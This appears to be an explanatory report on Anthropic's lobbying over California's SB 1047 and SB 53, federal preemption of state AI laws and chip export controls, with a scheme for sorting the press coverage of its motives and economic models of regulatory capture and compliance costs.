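# Anthropic's lobbying on AI laws and how the press judged its motives

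## Anthropic, its four policy fights and the terms used

Anthropic is an American artificial intelligence company, based in San Francisco, that makes the Claude family of AI models. Seven former employees of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, founded it in January 2021, including Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela Amodei, the president. Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*, that the founders wanted a company that put safety more clearly first. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors have a legal duty to balance shareholders' interests with the public good. It had about 500 employees in 2024 and about 5,300 by September 2026. Its shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, and the company was worth $1.75 trillion by the end of that day.

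Anthropic has a reputation as the most safety-minded of the frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. In October 2026, *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026) called it "long seen as the safety-promoting frontier lab". The reputation comes partly from its executives' warnings about the technology they sell and partly from its 2023 safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic describes as the first in the industry. A safety framework is a developer's published plan for testing its models for catastrophic risk and limiting that risk. Some of Anthropic's own staff have disputed the reputation. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned in September 2026, wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were both "gambling with our lives".

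Since 2024 Anthropic has lobbied in four policy fights. The first two were in California, over SB 1047, a 2024 bill on catastrophic risks from the largest AI models, and SB 53, its narrower 2025 successor. The third is over federal attempts to override state AI laws, which began in 2025 with the moratorium, a proposal in Congress to bar states from regulating AI for ten years. The fourth is over sales of advanced AI chips to China. During 2026 the fight over state laws merged with a larger one over binding federal rules for frontier developers, because most federal proposals dealt with both.

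### How a company lobbies

In California, lobbying on a bill often starts with a position letter. A company writes to the chair of the committee considering the bill to say whether it supports or opposes it, and the committee's staff list the supporters and opponents in their analysis for members. On SB 1047, Anthropic (2024) wrote to Buffy Wicks, chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee, and copied Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill. The seven-page letter described three types of provision the company wanted removed or changed and listed its proposed amendments.

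According to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026), Anthropic's lobbyists met members of both chambers of Congress and officials at the White House, the Commerce Department and the Treasury in the second quarter of 2026. Public records of such meetings seldom show more than the names of the offices and the general subject.

An endorsement is a public declaration of support for a bill. It has no legal force, but the bill's sponsor can tell colleagues that a company which would have to obey the law accepts it. Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 in a post on its website on 8 September 2025. Companies also publish statements for Congress as a whole. *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations* (Sunil, 2026) reported that on 10 June 2026 Anthropic asked lawmakers not to block state AI laws unless they passed a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks.

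Only a member of Congress can introduce a bill, but anyone, including a company, can draft one and give it to a member's staff. In October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft that Anthropic had been passing around Capitol Hill. Four days later, Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that the company would rewrite part of it. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal lobbying, said that policymakers had wanted to see the company's proposals as a bill, and that it had shared the text with a small number of congressional offices. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, reproduced Cimino's statement to criticize it.

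The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 requires organizations that lobby Congress or federal agencies to register and report. Under guidance from the U.S. House of Representatives, an organization with its own lobbyists is exempt only if it spends, and expects to spend, no more than $16,000 on lobbying in a quarter. Organizations that must register file an LD-1 form and then an LD-2 every quarter, according to the U.S. Congress' *LD User Manual* (2019). The LD-2 covers spending, the issues the lobbyists raised and the chambers and agencies they contacted. It has no field for the position they took, so a filing that lists "export controls" doesn't show whether the company wanted them tighter or looser. Federal filings also don't cover lobbying in Sacramento, which falls under California's own disclosure rules.

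Federal filings show that Anthropic's lobbying spending grew quickly from a small base. The company spent $3.1 million in 2025 and more than $3.5 million in the first half of 2026, Axios reported. In the second quarter of 2026 it spent nearly $2 million, compared with $1.2 million for OpenAI and $5.99 million for Meta, the largest spender among the technology companies. The Washington Examiner reported in *AI giant’s lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration* that Anthropic's spending rose from $180,000 in early 2024 to $1.1 million in late 2025. The newspaper calls these monthly sums, but companies report by the quarter, and three months at $1.1 million would exceed the total for 2025.

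Anthropic spends far more on political donations than on lobbying. Federal law bars companies from giving money to candidates for Congress, but they may give to independent groups that campaign for or against candidates. On 12 February 2026 Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to Public First, a group that backs candidates who favor AI safety rules. That was more than six times the company's lobbying spending in 2025. Public First's main opponent, Leading the Future, planned to spend $125 million on candidates who want lighter regulation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026). A second $20 million from Anthropic followed in late July, according to Earle's *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* (2026) in the New York Post.

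### Terms

*Support if amended* is a formal lobbying position in which a company does not support a bill as written but names the changes that would win its support. Anthropic took this position on SB 1047 in July 2024, promising to support the bill if legislators made every change on its list. It wrote that it "may or may not" support the bill if they made only some of the changes.

Many of those changes concerned *pre-harm enforcement*, the state's power to penalize or restrain a developer before any harm occurs. Under SB 1047 as it stood that July, for example, California could have sued a developer for inadequate safety testing even if its model had never hurt anyone. The usual alternative is to hold the developer liable in court after harm occurs.

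*Preemption* is a federal law's displacement of state laws. Congress can set a floor, which states may exceed, or a ceiling, which they may not, and most of the dispute over AI preemption has been about ceilings. For example, a House draft of June 2026 would have stopped states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Its sponsors were Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

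*Export controls* are government limits on selling advanced AI chips and related equipment abroad, chiefly to China. For example, Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, needs a Commerce Department license to sell its most powerful products to Chinese buyers. Anthropic has lobbied for strict chip controls, which are the subject of the policy fight. In June 2026, the Commerce Department also applied export controls to Anthropic's own newest models, and the company suspended access to them for more than two weeks.

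*Regulatory capture* is the shaping of regulation to serve the companies it regulates, for example through a license so expensive that only companies already in the market can afford it. Critics accuse Anthropic of it, often without explaining the mechanism. James Andrew Lewis, a former US diplomat, explained it to the New York Post: "You get a benefit from regulation because it hinders your competitors".

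### Timeline

The table runs from Anthropic's first letter on SB 1047 to early December 2026. By then members of Congress had put forward three major proposals on frontier AI, and none had become law, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026).

| Date | Event | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 23 July 2024 | Anthropic sends its "support if amended" letter | SB 1047 |
| 21 August 2024 | Anthropic writes to Governor Gavin Newsom about the amended bill | SB 1047 |
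| 29 September 2024 | Newsom vetoes the bill | SB 1047 |
| 30 April 2025 | Anthropic publishes its case for tighter chip controls | Chip exports |
| 1 July 2025 | The Senate votes 99–1 to remove the ten-year moratorium from a budget bill | State laws |
| 8 September 2025 | Anthropic endorses the bill | SB 53 |
| 29 September 2025 | Newsom signs the bill | SB 53 |
| October 2025 | Dario Amodei publishes a statement on state laws and chip sales to China | State laws, chip exports |
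| 8 December 2025 | President Trump says Nvidia may sell its H200 chips to approved buyers in China | Chip exports |
| 11 December 2025 | Trump signs an executive order against state AI laws | State laws |
| 12 February 2026 | Anthropic announces its first $20 million for Public First | Donations |
| 4 June 2026 | Obernolte and Trahan release their House draft | State laws |
| 10 June 2026 | Anthropic asks Congress not to block state laws without a "rigorous" federal law | State laws |
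| 12 June 2026 | Anthropic suspends its newest models after the government restricts them | Export controls on models |
| July 2026 | Obernolte and Trahan introduce the FRONTIER Act | Federal rules |
| Late July 2026 | Anthropic gives a second $20 million to Public First | Donations |
| September 2026 | Amodei calls for an industry-wide slowdown in AI development | Federal rules |
| 16 October 2026 | Politico publishes Anthropic's draft bill | Federal rules, state laws |
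| 20 October 2026 | News breaks that Anthropic will rewrite the draft's wording on state laws | Federal rules, state laws |
| 19 November 2026 | Anthropic's shares begin trading | Stock market listing |
| 4 December 2026 | Three major frontier AI proposals are before Congress | Federal rules |

### How the news coverage is sorted

Reporters have covered all of these fights, but they differ in how far they go into Anthropic's reasons. To make the coverage comparable, this report assigns each news article one of four labels. *Motive not discussed* means the reporter gives Anthropic's position without asking why the company holds it. *Company's reason only* means the reporter gives only Anthropic's stated reason. *Charge and denial* means someone accuses the company of self-interest, the company replies, and the reporter checks neither claim. *Interest examined* means the reporter uses documents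 or figures to work out what Anthropic stood to gain or lose.

The examples below are inventions. They imagine four reporters covering the same event, Anthropic's support for a fictional Model Testing Act.

| Label | Invented headline | Invented sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Motive not discussed | Anthropic Backs Model Testing Act | "The company told senators on Tuesday that it supports the bill, which goes to a vote next week." |
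| Company's reason only | Anthropic Backs Testing Act, Citing Bioweapons | "Untested models could help someone build a weapon, a spokesperson said in explaining the company's support." |
| Charge and denial | Start-ups Call Anthropic's Support for Testing Act a Power Grab | "One founder accused the company of trying to price out competitors, which Anthropic denied." |
| Interest examined | Testing Act Would Cost Anthropic Little and Smaller Rivals Millions | "Anthropic's published reports show that it already runs nine of the bill's ten tests, while two smaller developers run none and would each pay about $4 million a year." |

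The last label, interest examined, depends on the work the reporter did, so an article would get it even if the figures showed that Anthropic would lose money from a bill it supported. An article that contains both an accusation and the reporter's own check of it also gets this label. The labels don't measure quality, since a four-paragraph story about a committee vote may have good reason not to discuss motive.

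The counts cover only a sample of the coverage, the articles that research could find and open. The sample is less likely to include paywalled stories and older ones that no longer turn up in searches. Several of the outlets that follow technology policy most closely sell their reporting to subscribers, and their reporters may be the ones with time to go through filings. A handful of articles under one label is therefore good evidence that such coverage existed, but it doesn't reliably show how common it was. If a label has no articles, the search may simply have missed them.

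This report counts opinion pieces separately from news reports. Columnists and newsletter writers such as Mowshowitz set out to argue about Anthropic's actions and motives, so counting their work with the news reports would overstate reporters' interest in motive. Neither count includes Anthropic's own posts and letters, which are evidence of what the company asked for and the reasons it gave.

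## The view that Anthropic lobbies for safety

People who think Anthropic lobbies for safety start from the claim that an AI company following its commercial interest will spend too little on preventing catastrophes, so the law has to make it spend more. Anthropic made this claim in its July 2024 letter on SB 1047, writing that it did not believe "the private sector has adequate incentives to manage these risks effectively". The risks were the use of AI in large cyberattacks or to make biological weapons, and AI systems that act destructively on their own.

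Economists call this kind of problem a market failure. Suppose a company sells a model that helps someone release a dangerous virus. The victims bear nearly all the harm, while the company can lose no more than it owns. The company therefore has reason to spend less on prevention than the harm would justify, even if it has no competitors.

In the letter, Anthropic proposed that each large developer write and publish its own safety framework. If weaknesses in the framework contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share the liability, even if someone else had misused the model. Anthropic argued that courts don't blame a laptop manufacturer when a terrorist uses its laptop to plan an attack, because the manufacturer can't prevent it, but a developer can train an AI model to refuse. The company preferred liability to detailed rules because nobody yet knew which safety measures worked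 best.

Liability only deters a company up to the amount it can pay. Nolan (2026), in the Fortune article *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reported that Anthropic had warned investors in its October 2026 prospectus that no single insurer could cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident, and that the whole insurance industry might not be able to either. The warning supports Anthropic's claim that private incentives are inadequate, but it also weakens the case for relying on liability to fix them.

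When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, it also argued that without the law, competition could push developers to cut back their safety work and tell the public less about it. The law would create a "level playing field", it said, by requiring every large developer to disclose its safety work.

Anthropic's own experience gives this argument some support. According to Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, Amodei said in October 2026 that rivals sometimes use the strictness of Anthropic's safeguards against biological weapons as a selling point against it. Anthropic has also dropped a safety commitment. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, quotes a criticism by Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer at the advocacy group Encode AI, that the third version of the Responsible Scaling Policy no longer commits the company to slow down or stop on its own if it cannot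 show that the risks are under control. Mowshowitz adds that Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. Whatever the reason, the change shows that a company can easily withdraw a voluntary commitment.

### A game with two companies

A simple game with invented numbers shows why a company might want a law that restricts it. Two AI labs each start with a profit of $10 billion a year and choose whether to test their models thoroughly or skip testing. Testing costs a lab $3 billion. If only one lab skips it, that lab releases its models sooner and takes $2 billion of business from the other. Each lab that skips testing also raises the risk of an accident that would damage the whole industry, and this added risk costs each lab $4 billion on average.

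| What the labs do | Profit without a law | Profit if the law fines a lab $3 billion for skipping |
|---|---|---|
| Both test | $7 billion each | $7 billion each |
| One tests, the other skips | Tester $1 billion, skipper $8 billion | Tester $1 billion, skipper $5 billion |
| Both skip | $2 billion each | Each loses $1 billion |

Without a law, a lab always earns more by skipping tests. If the other lab tests, a lab earns $8 billion by skipping and $7 billion by testing. If the other lab skips, a lab earns $2 billion by skipping and $1 billion by testing. So both skip and earn $2 billion each, although each would have earned $7 billion if both had tested.

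With the fine, a lab earns more by testing, whatever the other lab does. If the other lab tests, testing earns $7 billion and skipping earns $5 billion. If the other lab skips, testing earns $1 billion and skipping loses $1 billion. Both labs therefore test, and each earns $5 billion more than it did without the law. Any fine above $1 billion would work if the regulator caught every lab that skipped. If it caught only one in four, the fine would have to exceed $4 billion.

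A lab would lobby for this law whether its managers cared only about profit or only about preventing accidents. Anthropic's support for the law, which would benefit the company, is therefore not proof of either good or bad faith.

The result looks more suspicious if one lab would test even without a law. This case is the closest to how Anthropic describes itself, since the company wrote that SB 53 would "formalize practices" that it and many others already followed. Without a law, the careful lab earns $1 billion and its rival earns $8 billion. With the law, they each earn $7 billion. The rival can truthfully complain that the law costs it money and enriches the company that lobbied for it, even though the law also makes both labs safer.

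The game changes again if outsiders suffer most of the harm, as the 2024 letter suggested they would. Suppose each lab that skips testing costs both labs only $1 billion, because the public bears the rest. Each lab then earns $8 billion if both skip, compared with $7 billion if both test. A law that made both test would cost each lab $1 billion, so both would have a reason to oppose it. A lab that had been skipping would give up profit by supporting it.

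### The strongest bill that can pass

Amodei described Anthropic's lobbying strategy in a post on X in early December 2026, in reply to an AI safety advocate who had accused the company of inconsistency. 凤凰网 (ifeng) published the full text in Chinese translation in *一边训练Claude，一边给AI"踩刹车"？* (2026). Amodei wrote that Anthropic pushes for the strongest AI safety law it thinks is politically possible. In his view, a bill has little chance unless at least one large AI company agrees not to oppose it. He said he learned this from SB 1047, which the large companies disliked far more than most legislation. Their opposition suggests that they expected a safety law to cost them money.

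The strategy also depends on starting with modest laws and building on them. Amodei said that Anthropic had written a stronger draft of SB 53, and that the bill's author had to compromise to keep another large company neutral. Passing SB 53 then made it easier to promote stronger bills in other states. Anthropic had described this approach before Amodei gave his account. In the 2024 letter, the company argued that cutting SB 1047 back to its "safety core" could win it wider support, and in the SB 53 endorsement it listed ways to strengthen the law later, such as requiring more detail about safety tests.

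In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei gave another reason for starting small. He argued that lawmakers who wrote detailed rules before the risks were clear might burden companies and still miss the real dangers, while disclosure laws would produce the evidence for better rules. He wrote of these early measures, "These are not enough, but they have felt like all that was possible." He thought the situation had changed after Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, showed that AI could seriously threaten cybersecurity. He now wanted laws that required outside testing and let the government block dangerous models.

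In the December post, Amodei promised that Anthropic would support the five measures that *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) had proposed in November. They are internal risk assessments, mandatory testing and audits, outside evaluators with the same kind of access as employees, waiting periods to slow the use of AI to build better AI, and restrictions on models that fail safety requirements. He added that federal law should mainly set minimum standards that states can exceed. Outsiders can compare Anthropic's positions on future bills with this list.

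The company's past lobbying is harder to check, because most of it happened in private. Amodei wrote that behind each of his newspaper opinion pieces was a great deal of similar work the public never saw. He also said that Anthropic asks for the same things in private as in public. The draft bill Politico published in October is one of the few chances to test that claim, and it counts against him. Amodei conceded that its wording on preemption was too broad, and said he had not read the draft himself because it wasn't part of a major effort to pass a bill.

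The main objection to the strategy is that Anthropic decides which bill is the strongest that can pass, and it has money at stake in the answer. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says that its directors have to weigh shareholders' interests as well as the public good. Managers who would have to comply with a strict law have a reason to conclude that it can't pass, and they may believe this sincerely. The company's position also affects the outcome. If a bill needs at least one large AI company to accept it, a large company that withholds its support because it expects the bill to fail makes that failure more likely. Amodei's answer is that Anthropic was not yet a large company in 2024, but it is now.

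Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, applied the objection to the leaked draft, arguing that it read like Anthropic's "business interests winning out" and was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, which already had a Republican and a Democratic sponsor. Mowshowitz judged the draft stronger than the act in some ways and weaker in others. If Hashim is right, Anthropic was asking for less than some members of Congress had already proposed, though nobody knows whether the FRONTIER Act could pass. Critics can accept Anthropic's account of the risks and still make this objection. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial competition encourages a race to the bottom, but argued that the company winning the race shouldn't set the pace.

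In the December post, Amodei admitted that Anthropic is not free of bias and asked critics not to dismiss its views automatically. He argued that training and releasing models has taught the company how rules work in practice. For example, he thinks a law that makes an agency justify its decisions in court is often stricter than one that lets it block any model it likes, even though the latter sounds stricter, because an agency that has to explain itself works more carefully. He named no agency that behaves this way. A court requirement would also make it harder for the government to block Anthropic's own models, so the argument needs better evidence than the company's experience.

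### Political hostility and lost revenue

Anthropic's defenders also point to the harm its positions have done it, including political hostility, some of which is easy to confirm. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused the company of seeking regulatory capture through "fearmongering", which Amodei denied. *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) reported the exchange but checked neither side's claim, so it belongs under *charge and denial*. Sacks also denied that he was targeting Anthropic, and noted that the White House had recently approved its Claude app for government use.

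Reid Hoffman, a venture capitalist, defended Anthropic as "one of the good guys". He wrote that Anthropic, along with Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and others, was trying to deploy AI "the right way, thoughtfully, safely". Hoffman is a partner at Greylock, which by his own account has invested in Anthropic, so he had a financial interest in the company. Sacks replied by attacking Hoffman's political activities. Hoffman's post was about how companies release their products, so it is weak evidence of why Anthropic lobbies. It also praised Anthropic's competitors in the same terms, even though Anthropic was the only major AI lab to back SB 53.

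A year later, Anthropic told investors about the hostility in its IPO filing. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) quoted the company's statement that its "policy advocacy", among other things, had attracted "criticism from influential political figures". Anthropic said this could lead to investigations, selective enforcement of rules, or worse treatment over government contracts and visas for its staff. It also said it expected to keep speaking out on AI policy. Securities law penalizes false statements in a prospectus, which makes the filing more credible, but companies routinely list risks that never materialize.

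The government's harshest action against Anthropic came from a dispute over military use. Nolan reported that in February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to allow its use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Department of War also labeled the company a "supply-chain risk". A district court ruled in August that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic, but an appeals panel upheld the label in September, and the company has asked the full court to rehear the case. In his December post, Amodei blamed some of the government's hostility on Anthropic's work for state AI laws. That may be true, but the military dispute is enough to explain the ban. He also said that an investor had made mafia-like threats to force the company to oppose SB 1047, but he didn't name the investor, so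 outsiders can't check the claim.

Revenue is harder still to check. In October 2026 Amodei answered Calvin with a list of nine decisions from the previous year that he said had made AI safer and cost Anthropic commercially. Only a few involved lobbying, such as its support for SB 53 and for export controls on chips, and most were business decisions, such as refusing Chinese-controlled customers. Amodei said Anthropic had its Mythos-class models in February but held back their general release until June to strengthen its safeguards against cyberattacks. He thought the delay had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Outsiders can confirm the release date, but only Anthropic knows how much the delay cost. Mowshowitz accepts that the nine decisions were expensive, but thinks other legitimate considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them.

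Some of these costs may also bring in business. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that Anthropic wants to show that a careful company can succeed commercially, and to get AI companies to compete on safety. He calls this a "race to the top". If this works, a reputation for safety attracts customers, and some of what Anthropic spends to earn it is an investment.

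## The view that Anthropic lobbies to burden its rivals

David Sacks is the best-known critic to accuse Anthropic of using regulation against its competitors. He co-founded Craft Ventures, which invests in technology startups, and in October 2025 he was also President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. That month Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy, published an essay saying he was "deeply afraid" of AI's trajectory (Lee, *Anthropic’s AI Principles Make It a White House Target*, 2025). Sacks replied on X the next day, 14 October: "Anthropic is running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering." He also called the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem" (Pietsch, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, 2025).

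Sacks claimed that Anthropic frightens lawmakers to get the rules it wants, and that it is the main cause of state laws that hurt startups. The first claim is about motive and the second is about effects, so either could be true without the other. He didn't explain in the post how the regulatory capture was supposed to work.

The charge returned in a larger form in August 2026 on the All-In podcast, which Sacks cohosts, as Kahn (2026) described in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* Investor Gavin Baker said on the show that people he trusted had told him Amodei had said Anthropic could one day be the world's only private company. Baker took this as evidence that Anthropic wanted itself and the US government to decide who could use the most powerful AI. Sacks, who had left his White House post by then, called the idea "hubristic" and repeated the charge of regulatory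 capture. In Kahn's summary, Sacks believes that Anthropic wants strict rules that only it can easily follow, which would remove competition from startups and open-source models.

Anthropic's head of communications, Sasha de Marigny, called Baker's story "complete and utter nonsense". Baker then thanked an Anthropic researcher for correcting the record, but wrote that people in Silicon Valley believed the story because it fit Amodei's public statements. Sacks pointed out that Amodei had not denied it himself. Baker didn't name the people who told him, so the remark is hearsay, and the case for regulatory capture has to rest on other evidence. Nvidia has made a related accusation about Anthropic's support for chip export controls, and Sacks repeated his accusation about Amodei's proposals for federal rules in the autumn of 2026.

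### How a company can gain from rules that bind it

George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, gave the classic account of regulatory capture in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that industries usually seek regulation and shape it to suit themselves. A few companies can each gain a lot from a favorable rule, while the cost to each consumer is too small to fight over. Industries ask for favors such as subsidies, barriers to new competitors, limits on substitute products and help keeping prices up. Stigler tested the theory on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking freight from the railroads. States tended to allow heavier trucks where farmers used many of them, and where the railroads carried freight too far for trucks to compete.

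Stigler's theory explains why a whole industry might want a license that newcomers struggle to get, but not why one company would ask for a rule that its largest competitors dislike. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983), by Steven Salop and David Scheffman, covers that case. A company can gain from a law that raises its own costs if the market price rises by more. Suppose a law adds $1 to Anthropic's cost of serving each customer and $3 to its rivals' costs. If the rivals raise their prices and the market price goes up by $2, Anthropic earns $1 more from each customer it keeps. It doesn't have to drive anyone out of business or lose money first, as a company does when it cuts prices to ruin a competitor. The paper mentions mandatory product standards as a cheap way to raise rivals' costs, because a company that already meets the standard pays almost nothing. Sacks alleges something close to this.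 Anthropic published its safety framework in 2023, so a law that made every developer publish one would cost it little.

The economist Bruce Yandle explained in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) how rules that burden competitors win votes. Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales for religious reasons, while bootleggers gained because the bans closed their legal competitors for a day. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for the law, so the bootleggers never had to argue for it. In the AI version, safety campaigners are the Baptists and Anthropic is the bootlegger. The comparison is loose, because Anthropic publicly makes the moral argument itself. Yandle's story also doesn't settle whether a law is good, since a Sunday ban has the same effect on drinking whether or not bootleggers supported it.

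### What a $10 million rule would cost

Regulation favors large companies when the cost of complying is about the same for everyone. If a law cost each developer $10 million a year for lawyers, reports and testing staff, a company with $500 million in annual revenue would spend 2% of it on compliance. A company with $7 billion would spend about 0.14%. Anthropic's run rate, meaning its revenue at the time projected over a full year, was $7 billion in October 2025.

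The table adds a startup with $20 million in revenue and two larger companies. Kahn cites a Bloomberg report that Anthropic's run rate had reached $65 billion by August 2026. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had revenue of about $350 billion in 2024. The last column applies an exemption for companies with revenue below $500 million, the threshold in SB 53.

| Annual revenue | Cost as a share of revenue, no exemption | Cost as a share of revenue, with exemption |
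|---|---|---|
| $20 million | 50% | None |
| $499 million | 2% | None |
| $500 million | 2% | 2% |
| $7 billion (Anthropic, October 2025) | 0.14% | 0.14% |
| $65 billion (Anthropic, August 2026) | 0.015% | 0.015% |
| $350 billion (Alphabet, 2024) | 0.003% | 0.003% |

An exemption spares the startup the entire cost of a law that would otherwise ruin it, and leaves the heaviest burden on a company that has just crossed the threshold. If that company makes a 10% profit, or $50 million, compliance takes a fifth of that profit. The burden shrinks quickly if the company grows as Anthropic did, from a revenue run rate of $1 billion to $7 billion in nine months.

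The companies that remain covered include Google, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI. All four had more revenue than Anthropic in October 2025, so a fixed cost would have taken a smaller share of their revenue. Anthropic would have had the advantage only over developers with revenue between $500 million and $7 billion. One was probably Elon Musk's xAI, which had bought the social network X that March. Nolan reported that Musk endorsed Sacks's accusation in a one-word post.

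Anthropic's growth has since made the same rule more favorable to it. At $65 billion in revenue, its compliance cost as a share of revenue is 1/130 that of a company at the threshold. An exemption for small companies protects fewer of them each year if the industry grows and legislators don't raise the threshold.

A fixed annual cost is also poorly suited to the strategy that Salop and Scheffman described. It doesn't change what a developer spends to serve one more customer, so an established rival has little reason to raise its prices. It helps Anthropic mainly if it deters another developer from entering the market. Rules that add to the cost of every use, such as a duty to monitor users for signs of weapons research, would fit the theory better.

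### Amodei's replies

Amodei answered Sacks in a statement that Anthropic published on 21 October 2025. He wrote that SB 53 exempts companies with revenue below $500 million, and that Anthropic had supported the exemption and proposed an early version of it. He also argued that harming startups would be bad business for Anthropic, because tens of thousands of them use Claude.

Anthropic's concern for startups predated its response to Sacks. Five weeks earlier, in its endorsement of SB 53, it had praised the bill's exemptions and written that smaller companies "should not bear unnecessary regulatory burdens". The exemptions are strong evidence against the claim that the law was meant to crush ordinary startups.

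The argument about customers is weaker. Most startups that use Claude build products with it, while a few startups train competing models. Anthropic benefits from having more startups that build on Claude, but it would make more money if fewer trained rival models. It could burden a rival developer without losing a customer. This would indirectly raise prices for startups that buy AI models, since competition among developers keeps prices down.

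By August 2026 Amodei was making a broader claim, writing in his reply to Baker that Anthropic tries "very hard" to design proposals that slow down frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage. He cited SB 53 and SB 1047, since both had thresholds, and government testing, which Anthropic wants to be more rigorous for frontier models than for weaker ones. He also cited *Pacing the Frontier*, a July open letter in which AI company employees called for ways to slow AI development. In Anthropic's preferred version, only the most advanced models would slow down, and companies that were catching up could carry on.

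Amodei overstated one of these examples when he wrote that the two California bills "completely exempt" companies below their thresholds. In SB 53, the $500 million revenue threshold applies only to the heavier duties. Any company that trains a model with enough computing power must report serious safety incidents, whatever its revenue.

He also rejected the assumption that regulation concentrates power. He compared formal rules to courts, which can seem elitist but protect vulnerable people better than mob justice. He argued that AI concentrates power anyway because the best models need enormous computing power, and that releasing models for anyone to download would help somewhat but would mostly move power to the companies with the most chips. Sacks replied that a regulator for AI would be like the Department of Motor Vehicles, with models waiting in long queues for approval, and that American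 companies would fall behind Chinese ones that faced no such constraint.

Kahn sided mostly with Amodei. He pointed out that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules, although large chains probably find the rules easier to follow. He added that the car industry is concentrated, but mainly for reasons other than safety rules. His comparison is a good answer to the claim that all safety regulation destroys competition. It is less useful for judging Anthropic's motives, because restaurant chains could lobby for an excellent food safety law to hurt small cafés.

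### Large rivals and later entrants

OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047 in 2024. Anthropic was the only major AI company to support SB 53 publicly, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*, and OpenAI said after the bill passed that it could "live with it". One would expect more support from the largest developers if the two bills had served their interests.

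This record is strong evidence against Stigler's kind of capture, in which an industry gets the rules it wants. It is much weaker evidence against a strategy of raising rivals' costs, because a company that wanted to burden OpenAI and Google would expect them to object. But Anthropic wrote in its endorsement of SB 53 that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft had already adopted similar safety practices. This suggests that the law mostly required these companies to do what they already did, so it cost them little more than it cost Anthropic and would have been a weak way to hurt them.

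Sacks's claim that Anthropic was the main cause of state regulation also looks exaggerated. Colorado passed a broad law on discrimination by AI systems in May 2024, sixteen months before Anthropic endorsed SB 53. His claim is stronger on the moratorium, since Anthropic opposed it and the Senate's vote left states free to legislate. But the vote was 99–1, and many other groups opposed the moratorium too.

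Sacks's argument is stronger for companies that don't exist yet. A new lab might stay exempt for years and then become subject to rules that its established competitors helped to write. How much this matters depends on what the threshold measures. SB 53 bases its heavier duties on revenue, so a new lab can train an advanced model before it has to comply with them. Anthropic's revenue run rate was about $1 billion at the start of 2025, so it would probably have been exempt from such duties for its first four years. SB 1047 used the cost of training a model, so it could have covered a lab that hadn't sold anything yet. Amodei says Anthropic objected to that bill's lower threshold.

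Even a lab that lost its exemption early might barely notice a $10 million compliance cost, which would add only 1% if the lab spent $1 billion on training. The cost of computing would keep out far more newcomers than the law would. This supports Amodei's view that AI tends toward concentration with or without regulation.

Delay could hurt new labs more than paperwork would. If every frontier model had to wait two months for government approval, a large developer could sell its older models in the meantime. A new lab with only one model would have nothing to sell and would have to keep paying its staff from its investors' money. Anthropic prefers lighter tests for weaker models, which would spare many newcomers, but only until they catch up with the leaders and become a serious threat to Anthropic. Amodei wrote in August that he also supported testing models with downloadable weights once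 they come close to the frontier.

Amodei is right that a general slowdown helps companies that are behind, because the leaders stop pulling away. It can also help the leaders, since each can sell its current model for longer before a competitor makes it obsolete, but only if everyone slows down. Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, based on the company's share prospectus, that Anthropic would adopt the pacing measures only if the whole industry did, apart from admitting outside evaluators. A careful company afraid of being overtaken by reckless ones would insist on the same condition, so the condition isn't evidence of whether Anthropic is motivated by safety or commercial advantage.

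### What Anthropic told its investors

A prospectus is useful for finding a company's commercial strategy because investors want to know how the company will make money. Anthropic filed its prospectus on 26 October 2026, and about 94 of its roughly 300 pages cover risks, according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026).

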